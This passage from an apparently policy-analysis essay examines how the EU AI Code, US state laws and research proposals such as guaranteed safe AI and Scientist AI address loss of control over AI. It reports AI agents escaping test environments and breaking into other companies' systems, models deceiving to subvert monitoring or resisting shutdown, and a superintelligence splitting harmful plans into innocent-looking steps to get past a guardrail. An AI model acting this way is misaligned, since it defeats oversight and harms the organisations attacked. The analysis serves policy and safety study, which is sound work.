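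If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has taken measures to reduce the risk and assessed it again. This is the strictest rule in the Code, and it applies before a product reaches the market. But the developer decides whether the rule applies to its own model. It bears part of the burden of proof, because it has to give the AI Office a detailed justification, similar to a safety case, by the time the model goes on sale, but it doesn't need the office's approval.

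Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. This is a small version of the forecast in step 1, limited to each company's own products. The estimates could become useful evidence, because a regulator could later compare them with what happened.

### Which parts dictate design

The Code requires only that safety measures be appropriate and hold up against attempts to defeat them. The specific measures it lists are examples. They include filtering training data that could teach a model to misrepresent its reasoning, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to a few vetted users first. The list also includes methods that give quantitative guarantees of safety and methods for making a model's written reasoning more transparent.

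The list does not include an off switch, which is strange because the definition of loss of control includes being unable to shut a model down. Signatories may have to withdraw or recall a model that is too risky, and they could hardly do so without a way to stop it. But the Code does not require them to build one, test it, or show that it works when a model resists shutdown.

The security rules are more specific. They treat AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies, and call for sandboxes (isolated environments) to stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere. Developers must keep a register of every device that stores the weights and encrypt the weights in transit. They may replace any of these methods with another that achieves the same objective.

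| Part of the Code | What it requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Always assess loss of control | Process |
| Acceptance decision | Set tiers, add a margin, stop if the risk is too high | Process, with a conditional prohibition |
| Safety measures | Robust measures of the developer's choice | Result, with the design left open |
| Security measures | Sandboxes against self-copying, or an equivalent | Design of the surroundings |
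| Incident reports | Report a serious cyber breach within five days | Process |

The Code's nearest thing to a design requirement is therefore a rule about the model's surroundings, the sandbox. IEEE's committee wanted such restraints only as fail-safes. But an inspector can check a sandbox, whereas nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would accept correction. The sandbox rule also covers the kind of failure that companies reported in 2026. But it mainly concerns a model that copies its own weights, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to do.

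### Signing and refusing

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply either way. Under *Article 55*, a developer that does not sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

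Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, since Article 55 never mentions tiers, margins or sandboxes. However, the Act is so brief on this subject that any usable guidance would have to add something, and Meta could still show compliance in its own way. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes the duties on loss of control. It called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the Code harmful to innovation.

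### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests covered how developers secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. The rest went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

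The Commission's tone changed after the agent breaches. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

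Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the breaches began in tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

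This answer lets the Commission act but fits the purpose of the rules poorly. A developer has to assess the risk of escape before the escape happens, so a duty that begins with the escape comes too late. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which covers risks that stem from a model's "development". But Article 55 binds providers of models on the market, and a company might never sell the model in question. The Commission's case is probably easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model that took part in the same attack. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover systems that only do research inside AI companies.

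Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from 4 December, cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* calculates that the maximum for OpenAI would be just under €400 million, based on 2025 figures.

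The same outlet reports that nobody in Brussels is discussing a ban on any model. An EU official told AFP that dependence on the United States influences enforcement, and the AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit thinks the AI Office needs many more people with technical expertise. The chairs of the safety chapter made a similar complaint in 2025, when they asked for 100 staff in the office's safety unit. A developer's justification for its own tiers provides little assurance if the office has too few people who can find errors in it.

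### California, New York and Illinois

American states have pursued similar rules with higher thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, but only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's Code sets no such minimum for assessing loss of control.

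Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It has 15 days to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also report a model that deceives it to subvert monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report in California. The Code requires developers to report a serious cyber breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, whether or not anyone was hurt.

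SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only internally, which it explicitly covers. The developer's framework must address the risk that such a model circumvents oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and made the law similar to California's, including in how it treats a model that evades control. New York is stricter than California in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and in fining repeat offenders up to $3 million. Illinois also has a frontier-model law, SB 315. Neither California nor New York requires a model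 to have any property that would stop it from evading control.

### The precautionary principle and the right to life

The precautionary principle, which began in environmental law, holds that governments should not postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm merely because scientists are uncertain about it. The seventh recital of the Code's safety chapter extends the principle to systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and adds that developers should consider where research and adoption seem to be heading. A signatory therefore cannot ignore a danger just because its current model does not pose it.

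Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, use the principle to argue for regulating AI as a technology, from the research stage onward, as well as its individual uses. In one of their examples, researchers spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then gave advice on recreating the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. A rule that applied only to finished products would come too late, because anyone with the weights could remove the developer's safeguards. However, the example concerns misuse by people, so it supports early regulation more than it supports fears of losing control.

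Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate. Their premise is that experts disagree about the probability of human extinction from AI but generally accept that it is above zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty does not excuse inaction. They also argue that human rights treaties oblige states to protect life from threats by private actors as well as by their own officials, so a state that lets companies develop such a technology without adequate rules would violate the right to life.

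Courts have accepted a similar argument before. In the Urgenda case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the right to life, among other rights, to order the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court could name a figure because governments had endorsed a large body of climate science that included targets. AI has no equivalent. A survey of researchers shows they are worried, but a judge could not derive a compute threshold or a requirement for an off switch from it. The legal status of the precautionary principle is also contested, and the United States, where most frontier developers are based, has long resisted treating it as binding.

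The human-rights argument is therefore more convincing as a reason for states to act than as a reason for any particular design requirement. A state could plausibly meet its obligation with the AI Act. Druzin and colleagues think the Act falls short because it does not directly address extinction or a system's escape from human control. They are right about extinction, but Recital 110 of the Act mentions the control problem, and the final Code made assessing it compulsory.

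### The objection that the risk is speculative

Some participants in the drafting objected that loss of control was too speculative to belong in rules with legal consequences. EU case law gives this objection some support. In the Pfizer case of 2002, an EU court held that authorities cannot base precautions on a purely hypothetical risk and need some scientific evidence, even if it is incomplete. The court still upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that it endangered people. The AI Act draws a similar line with the phrase "reasonably foreseeable".

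The objection was also about priorities. The second draft of the Code included large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, but the third draft removed it while keeping loss of control. Members of the European Parliament protested that a harm people already suffered had become optional. The change follows from the Act's definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, because much simpler software can also discriminate. That is a fair reading of the law, but under this definition new dangers take priority over familiar ones.

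In the final text, the drafters answered the charge of speculation by including the precautionary recital and limiting what follows from it. Scrutiny must be proportionate to the risk, and when in doubt, signatories should interpret the list in light of both the probability and the severity of harm. The drafters also shortened the chapter, cutting the commitments for the most capable models from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to 10 in the final version.

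The reply works well for the duty to assess. Testing whether a model can evade oversight costs little compared with training it, and a developer that finds no danger can carry on. To justify this duty, loss of control only has to be likely enough to be worth checking. The reply is weaker when the safety margin requires a developer to halt a model, because nobody knows how large the margin should be for an unprecedented event. The Code lets the company set the margin, which protects the company from the regulator's speculation but also lets it choose a convenient number.

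Part of the objection no longer holds. When the drafters finished in July 2025, most of the available evidence came from laboratory tests. A year later, agents from several companies had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, still suspects that some warnings about extinction are marketing and describes the present risks as mainly about cybersecurity. The danger that a model will prevent its developer from shutting it down remains speculative outside the laboratory. The Code requires an assessment of that danger but does not require a working off switch.

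## Requiring a different kind of system: guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI

The off-switch bills and the European Code apply to AI systems as companies now build them, and call for a switch, an assessment or a safeguard. Two research proposals call for a different kind of system, on the view that training a neural network and then testing it cannot make a superhuman system safe. Under guaranteed safe AI, a system could act only after a separate program had shown that the action would stay within agreed limits on risk. Scientist AI would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the European Code, co-wrote the main paper on each proposal.

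### Why testing falls short

OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. A malicious developer could also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it.

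Testing is also a slow way to show that a failure is very rare. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes N trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs

(1 − 1/100,000)^N ≤ 0.05

which takes about 300,000 trials without a single failure. The trials must also resemble real use. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this record could stop being a good guide if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars. For loss of control the problem is worse, since no developer can give a model 300,000 real opportunities to take power.

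Their alternative is the kind of theory engineers use for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but engineers developed some of that theory by studying bridges that had fallen. According to step 3 of the argument from superintelligence, people may not get the chance to learn from failures this way.

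### How a proof would gate each action

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces evidence that outsiders can audit, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI can be an inscrutable neural network, because nothing it produces reaches the world unless verification succeeds.

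Each part can be weak or strong:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by another opaque AI | Comprehensive rules that people have written in a formal language |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

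As an invented example, take a pump that gives a hospital patient a dose of painkiller every hour. An AI chooses the dose. Let c be the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood just after the last dose, in milligrams per litre, and let u be the next dose in milligrams. By the time of the next dose, a fraction a of the drug remains, and each new milligram raises the concentration by b. The new concentration is therefore

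c′ = a × c + b × u

The world model consists of this equation and two ranges that cover differences between patients: a lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and b between 0.04 and 0.05. The specification is that the concentration must never exceed 10. The verifier only has to check the worst case:

0.9 × c + 0.05 × u ≤ 10

Suppose c is 8 and the AI proposes 80 mg. The worst case is 7.2 + 4 = 11.2, so the verifier rejects the dose. If the AI proposes 50 mg, the worst case is 9.7 and the pump delivers the dose. The AI's reasons for proposing a dose don't affect either result. A dose of zero always passes, because a concentration of 10 or less can only fall when no drug is added. The pump therefore always has a permitted action, so the proof covers every future hour as well as the next one.

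The guarantee applies only to patients and drugs that fit the world model. If the patient's kidneys are failing and 95% of the drug remains after an hour, the approved dose of 50 mg takes the concentration to 10.1. If a nurse loads the pump with a double-strength solution, the concentration could reach 12.2. The mathematics is still correct in both cases, but the world model doesn't match the patient or the drug. The specification is also incomplete, because a pump that never relieved pain would satisfy it.

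Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the first kind of error. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system with a valid proof will meet its specification over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an ε of 1 in 10,000 per hour, the pump's guarantee is 98.3% over a week but only 42% over a year. These are minimum figures, since a wrong model does not always lead to an overdose. But the guarantee weakens so quickly that a one-off certificate is a poor basis for running a system indefinitely.

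They therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. The pump could compare each blood reading with the predicted range and switch to a simple backup controller if a reading falls outside it. Switching off may be unsafe, as it would be for a self-driving car on a motorway, so the backup has to bring the system to a safe state. A regulator could also approve a system for a limited time, after which it would have to pass verification again.

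The system behind the gate might harm people if it could, so the gate is still a restraint of the kind that IEEE's committee wanted only as a fail-safe.

### Hardware that refuses unproven code

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose building safety checks into hardware. Powerful chips would run only "proof-carrying code", meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet a formal specification. Laboratory equipment, drones and chip factories would have similar checks. If terrorists asked an AI to help them make a virus, the AI would refuse to design it, the data centre would not run an uncertified AI, and the DNA synthesis machine would not fill the order.

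The scheme relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. One checker for ordinary mathematics is only 300 lines of Python. AI systems could write both the programs and the proofs as long as people kept control of the checker, because even a superintelligence cannot prove something false. According to a theorem on containing a superintelligence, no program can always tell whether another program is harmful. The checker does not need to make that judgment, because it can reject any program that lacks a proof.

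Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a formal theory has a proof. They reason that if no proof exists that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is a good reason to distrust systems without proofs but a weaker reason to trust systems with them, because the theorem is about formal models. In the pump example, a patient could come to harm while the model remained safe. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

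They expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so an AI would have to translate what a network has learned into ordinary code. They concede that a network may need to reach the level of AGI before it can do this for itself, which some researchers think would be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could do the translation by inspecting the network's internal workings, but in 2023 people still did most of this inspection by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by checking what the network produces rather than verifying the network itself.

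The hardware scheme would also concentrate power, because whoever wrote the specification would decide what every powerful computer in the world could do. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest building in voting rules for changing the specification, but they don't say who would get a vote.

### What Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has produced

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. Under the original plan, researchers would build a "gatekeeper" AI and show that it worked in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

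In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning project that was meant to develop the AI for this plan. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications. Its *Safeguarded AI* page says the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available".

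Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before. The programme now focuses on tools that let many AI agents write and check formal proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application.

According to its list of *Safeguarded AI* projects, ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, many of them on mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems. In a more practical project on the supply of medicines, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their supply chains, and is now working with companies to test possible uses. This is useful groundwork, but it is a long way from a verifier that could supervise a general-purpose agent.

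The cybersecurity work has a better precedent. About a decade ago, an American military research programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The proofs took enormous effort, which AI may reduce. According to *Funding opportunities*, ARIA is now offering three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and other teams will then attack that software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as a cut-off for proposals, and the whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

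ARIA changed its plan before trying to build a full gatekeeper, so the change does not show that one is impossible. It does show how hard it is for this kind of research to keep up with AI progress. Rapid progress makes step 1 of the argument from superintelligence more plausible, but it also led the main public programme to turn from gating AI towards protecting other systems against it. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann concedes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

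### Scientist AI: prediction without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the danger comes from combining superhuman ability with agency, meaning the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Like Kaindl and Ferdigg, they argue that people cannot state goals without loopholes and that a system may not adopt even a well-stated goal. They also cite a mathematical result that a system trying to maximize its reward would do best by seizing control of the reward and protecting itself, if it could. This result is weaker evidence about current models than it may seem, because training a model with rewards does not guarantee that it will pursue reward as such. But even if a model pursues something else, a slightly wrong goal becomes more dangerous when the model is very capable.

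Their solution is to keep the intelligence and remove the agency. A chatbot learns partly by imitating people, including people who lie, whereas a Scientist AI would try to explain why people write what they do. If it read that a herb cures cancer, for example, it would weigh whether the author wrote this because the herb works or because the author sells it. The system would consist of a world model that generates theories about the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop this idea.

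When used as a guardrail, the system would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm, and block the action if the probability was above a limit set by people. In simplified form, it would average over the theories that fit the data:

P(harm | action) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose an agent wants to install an update on a hospital's computers. One theory, with a probability of 90%, gives a 0.1% chance of serious harm. Another, with a probability of 10%, says that the update conflicts with the ventilators and gives a 40% chance. The average is

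0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 4.1%

With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the update. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it. The guardrail therefore needs an accurate measure of its own uncertainty, but current models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

A very capable predictor might still become an agent by accident. It could learn, for instance, to make predictions that come true because people hear them, such as an election forecast that discourages one side's voters. Bengio and colleagues would therefore set a training objective that does not depend on the system's effects on the world. They would also have the system predict what would happen if it did not exist or nobody saw its answer. This removes the incentive to influence events, but it can make the answer less useful. For example, a forecast that a bank will survive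 if nobody hears the forecast is of little help to someone deciding whether to publish it.

Bengio and colleagues also claim that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power. Its training problem has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. By contrast, they cite experiments in which larger current models were more prone to deception. If the claim is right, developers would no longer have to choose between capability and safety. But the claim applies to the ideal solution, which a real network only approximates. An agent looking for ways past the guardrail would benefit from the cases where the approximation was poor.

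The 2025 paper is a research plan, argued without equations. A year earlier, Bengio, Michael Cohen and others had derived upper limits on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true, in a related theoretical paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their method searches for a theory that is plausible and pessimistic, so in the hospital example it could use the 40% estimate instead of the average. The limits hold only if the true theory is among those the system considers, which nobody could confirm for an open-ended task.

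### How either proposal could become law

Neither design is ready for a legislature to require. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prepare for a design that is ready. Regulators would decide which risks matter and how much of each is acceptable, and a developer would have to show that it stayed within those limits. The paper's example limit for widespread loss of control is a probability of 1 in 100,000. The European Code, by comparison, lets each company choose its own threshold.

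A developer could offer evidence from a model's behaviour, from its internal workings, or from the way it was built. The last category includes designs with mathematical guarantees. Wasil and colleagues write that if researchers discovered such a design, the government might have to require it for all models above a certain capability level. They accept that the design might take more time or money than current methods, so they expect companies to need government pressure to adopt it.

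The "if" in this proposal is important because a law that required a guaranteed safe design before one existed would ban every model above the capability level. Legislators could avoid an accidental ban by making the duty begin only after an independent body had found that a suitable design worked. Companies would then have a reason to delay that finding, so public funding for the research would have to come first.

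The limit of 1 in 100,000 also needs a period of time, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is far smaller than the same risk per day. The American rules for nuclear reactors, which Wasil and colleagues use as a model, include one. They require designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. A regulator could easily add a period to the AI limit, but it would be much harder to find a developer who could honestly calculate the risk for either period, because nobody has a record of past losses of control to work from.

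The physicist Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would use liability to influence how AI systems are designed. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes making developers of such systems strictly liable for harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. In some cases, executives could also face criminal charges. A company could avoid strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of these three properties or that the company could reliably control it.

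The painkiller pump would qualify because it is narrow, and a Scientist AI because it is passive. A capable general agent would need strong evidence that it can be controlled, which a verifier might provide. The law would therefore favour safer designs without naming one, so it could also accommodate a better design than either proposal if researchers found one.

But liability is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible or kills everyone who could sue it. Aguirre accepts that liability cannot prevent large-scale risks by itself and treats it as a quick first step. He would also require licences and, at the highest level, quantitative guarantees of safety before development. He would cap the computation behind any AI output at 10^27 operations, ten times the training threshold in SB 1047.

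### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

A proof about the physical world requires a model of it, and critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for an AI that acts everywhere. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a provably safe AGI would need an infeasible amount of computing power. He adds that any proof could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

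Dalrymple and colleagues have a convincing answer on physics. Current theories are extremely accurate under the conditions where computers operate, and a specification can forbid a system from leaving those conditions. Biology is harder because, as they acknowledge, the laws of physics are not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people without detailed facts about human cells.

They reply to the general objection about complexity that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but still accurate. They also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated plans for taking over must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

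The argument about takeover plans is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every plan that would cause harm. An AI could know enough to carry out an attack without knowing enough to verify that a system is safe. Its knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can inspect. The reply about assumptions is fair, but some safeguards assume much less than others. Cutting the power to a data centre, for example, doesn't require predicting how millions of people will respond to an AI's messages.

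People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible behaviour for each person and checking that the system is safe across the whole range. For a pump, the range might cover any response by a nurse within ten minutes of an alarm. For a very persuasive general assistant, it would have to include almost anything a person might be persuaded to do, so the verifier would reject nearly every message.

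The objection therefore holds, at least for now, against a general proof that a superintelligence is safe, but not against narrower guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a verified remote kill switch. A legislature could require such devices much sooner than it could require a guaranteed safe superintelligence, and the switch would come with a proof that it works, which SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act both lack.

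### The dispute over AI without goals

The idea of an AI that only gives advice is older than today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that researchers worried about AI had neglected "tool" AI. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route but leaves the driving to a person. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, because agents can do things for their owners and can learn better by choosing which information to seek.

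A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone who wanted to achieve a goal could write a short program that asked a Scientist AI to rate many possible actions and chose

the action a with the highest P(goal | a)

The program would carry out that action, report the result to the predictor and ask again. The combined system would be an agent with goals, even though the predictor still had none. If the predictor were superhuman, the agent would be too, and it would have all the problems with badly stated goals that Bengio and colleagues wanted to avoid.

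Most of the technical defences in the Scientist AI proposal are against agency that appears by accident, and do little against someone who adds it deliberately. To handle harmful requests, a second copy of the Scientist AI would check each answer and withhold any that would influence the world in unacceptable ways. This would work while the operator kept the check in place, but a thief with a copy of the model could remove the check. A legal requirement would therefore have to cover the whole system, including any program that acts on the model's answers, and include strict rules against theft. Even so, misusing the design takes a deliberate human decision, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary agent for someone who wants to prevent accidents, even if it does not prevent misuse.

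The commercial objection is harder to answer. Most customers would rather have an AI that books the flight than one that estimates the chance that a booking will succeed, and a company that sold only predictors would probably lose them. Bengio and colleagues reply that many of the most valuable uses do not need an agent. A Scientist AI could propose hypotheses and work out which experiment would best distinguish between them, and people could then run it. This is plausible for medical research, where laboratory work and clinical trials take most of the time anyway, but less so for programming, where customers want the finished program.

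Their more practical reply is that society can have agents if it insists, provided a Scientist AI checks what they do. This gives buyers most of what they want, but the Scientist AI can block harmless actions by mistake. If it blocks 1% of them, an agent will get through a task of 100 harmless actions without interruption only 37% of the time. A company whose customers complained about this would be tempted to raise the permitted level of risk, which is a reason for a regulator to set that level.

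Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of the extra cost to fall over time. A developer has to repeat an expensive set of tests for each new model, but it could reuse a good specification and verification method. Aguirre would make dangerous agents more expensive through strict liability, so that their price reflected the risk to everyone else. Both could narrow the cost gap between safe systems and ordinary agents, but neither would close it for a company that expected to win the market before any harm occurred, or for one in a country without strict liability. Aguirre therefore wants the United States and China to agree on limits for superintelligence.

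If companies build agents with guardrails, the law no longer has to ban agency. It could instead require capable agents to submit every important action to a separate system that can refuse it. An inspector could check compliance with this rule much more easily than whether a neural network has goals. Such a system might have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since attacking another company's servers is obviously harmful. A superintelligence would be much harder to check because it could break a harmful plan into steps that each looked innocent, and the guardrail would have to predict what the steps would do together.

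## Capability limits and waiting periods proposed by OpenAI and Anthropic

Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI would replace the way companies build their most capable systems, while OpenAI and Anthropic would keep the present method but limit how far or how fast it can go. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit on how much more intelligent AI may become than people. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a required waiting period before a new frontier model is used to help build its successor. Both companies know the problem better than most legislators do, but they also have an interest in the outcome because they would have to obey the rules they propose.

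### A limit that applies even to well-aligned AI

OpenAI wants AI developers to agree on two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". This is the more unusual of the two because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. The second is that a developer should pass each capability threshold, a measured level of ability, only after demonstrating that its safeguards are sufficient. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024.

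The usual reason for restricting superintelligence is that it might have the wrong goal, as in step 2 of the argument from superintelligence. OpenAI's reason is that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, whatever its goal. Even with a perfectly aligned system, which would do what people intended and let them correct it, people could keep the right to make a decision and still lose control of it. Suppose a finance minister asks an aligned superintelligence for a tax reform and receives 10,000 pages that no official can follow. She can refuse to sign, but she has no basis for deciding whether she should, and after ten such reforms have worked well, she will probably sign the next one without reading it.

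The limit also has a more practical purpose. It protects people who wrongly believe that they have solved alignment, since nobody could confirm that a system was perfectly aligned without understanding it. The drawback is that the limit would also hold back a system that really was safe, along with any medicines it might have discovered. OpenAI would reduce this drawback by raising the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It would let society decide the size of the gap.

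### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

A limit on intelligence requires a way to measure it. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Its chief scientist made the case for this eight days earlier, in Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage of N tokens that it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

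perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p_i)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the next token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, the average is ln 8 and the perplexity is 8, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report its logarithm instead, which in this example is about 2.08.

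The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the values Pachocki disclosed and the abilities that appeared at each level. The two middle columns below are calculated from the first column, assuming natural logarithms, and the probability is a geometric mean.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
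| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

These small differences add up over a long text. With an advantage of 0.08 per token, GPT-4 gives the correct continuation of 100 tokens about 3,000 times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

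Pachocki thinks later training mostly draws out intelligence that a model acquired by learning to predict. He therefore expects new abilities to appear as perplexity falls further, though he admits that nobody could have foreseen which ones would appear at which level. OpenAI does not know what models will be able to do between 0.68 and 0.70, and may not be testing for it. This uncertainty is a good reason to be careful, but it also makes any particular limit somewhat arbitrary. A regulator who chose 0.70 would be choosing the next unexplored level, with no evidence that danger begins there.

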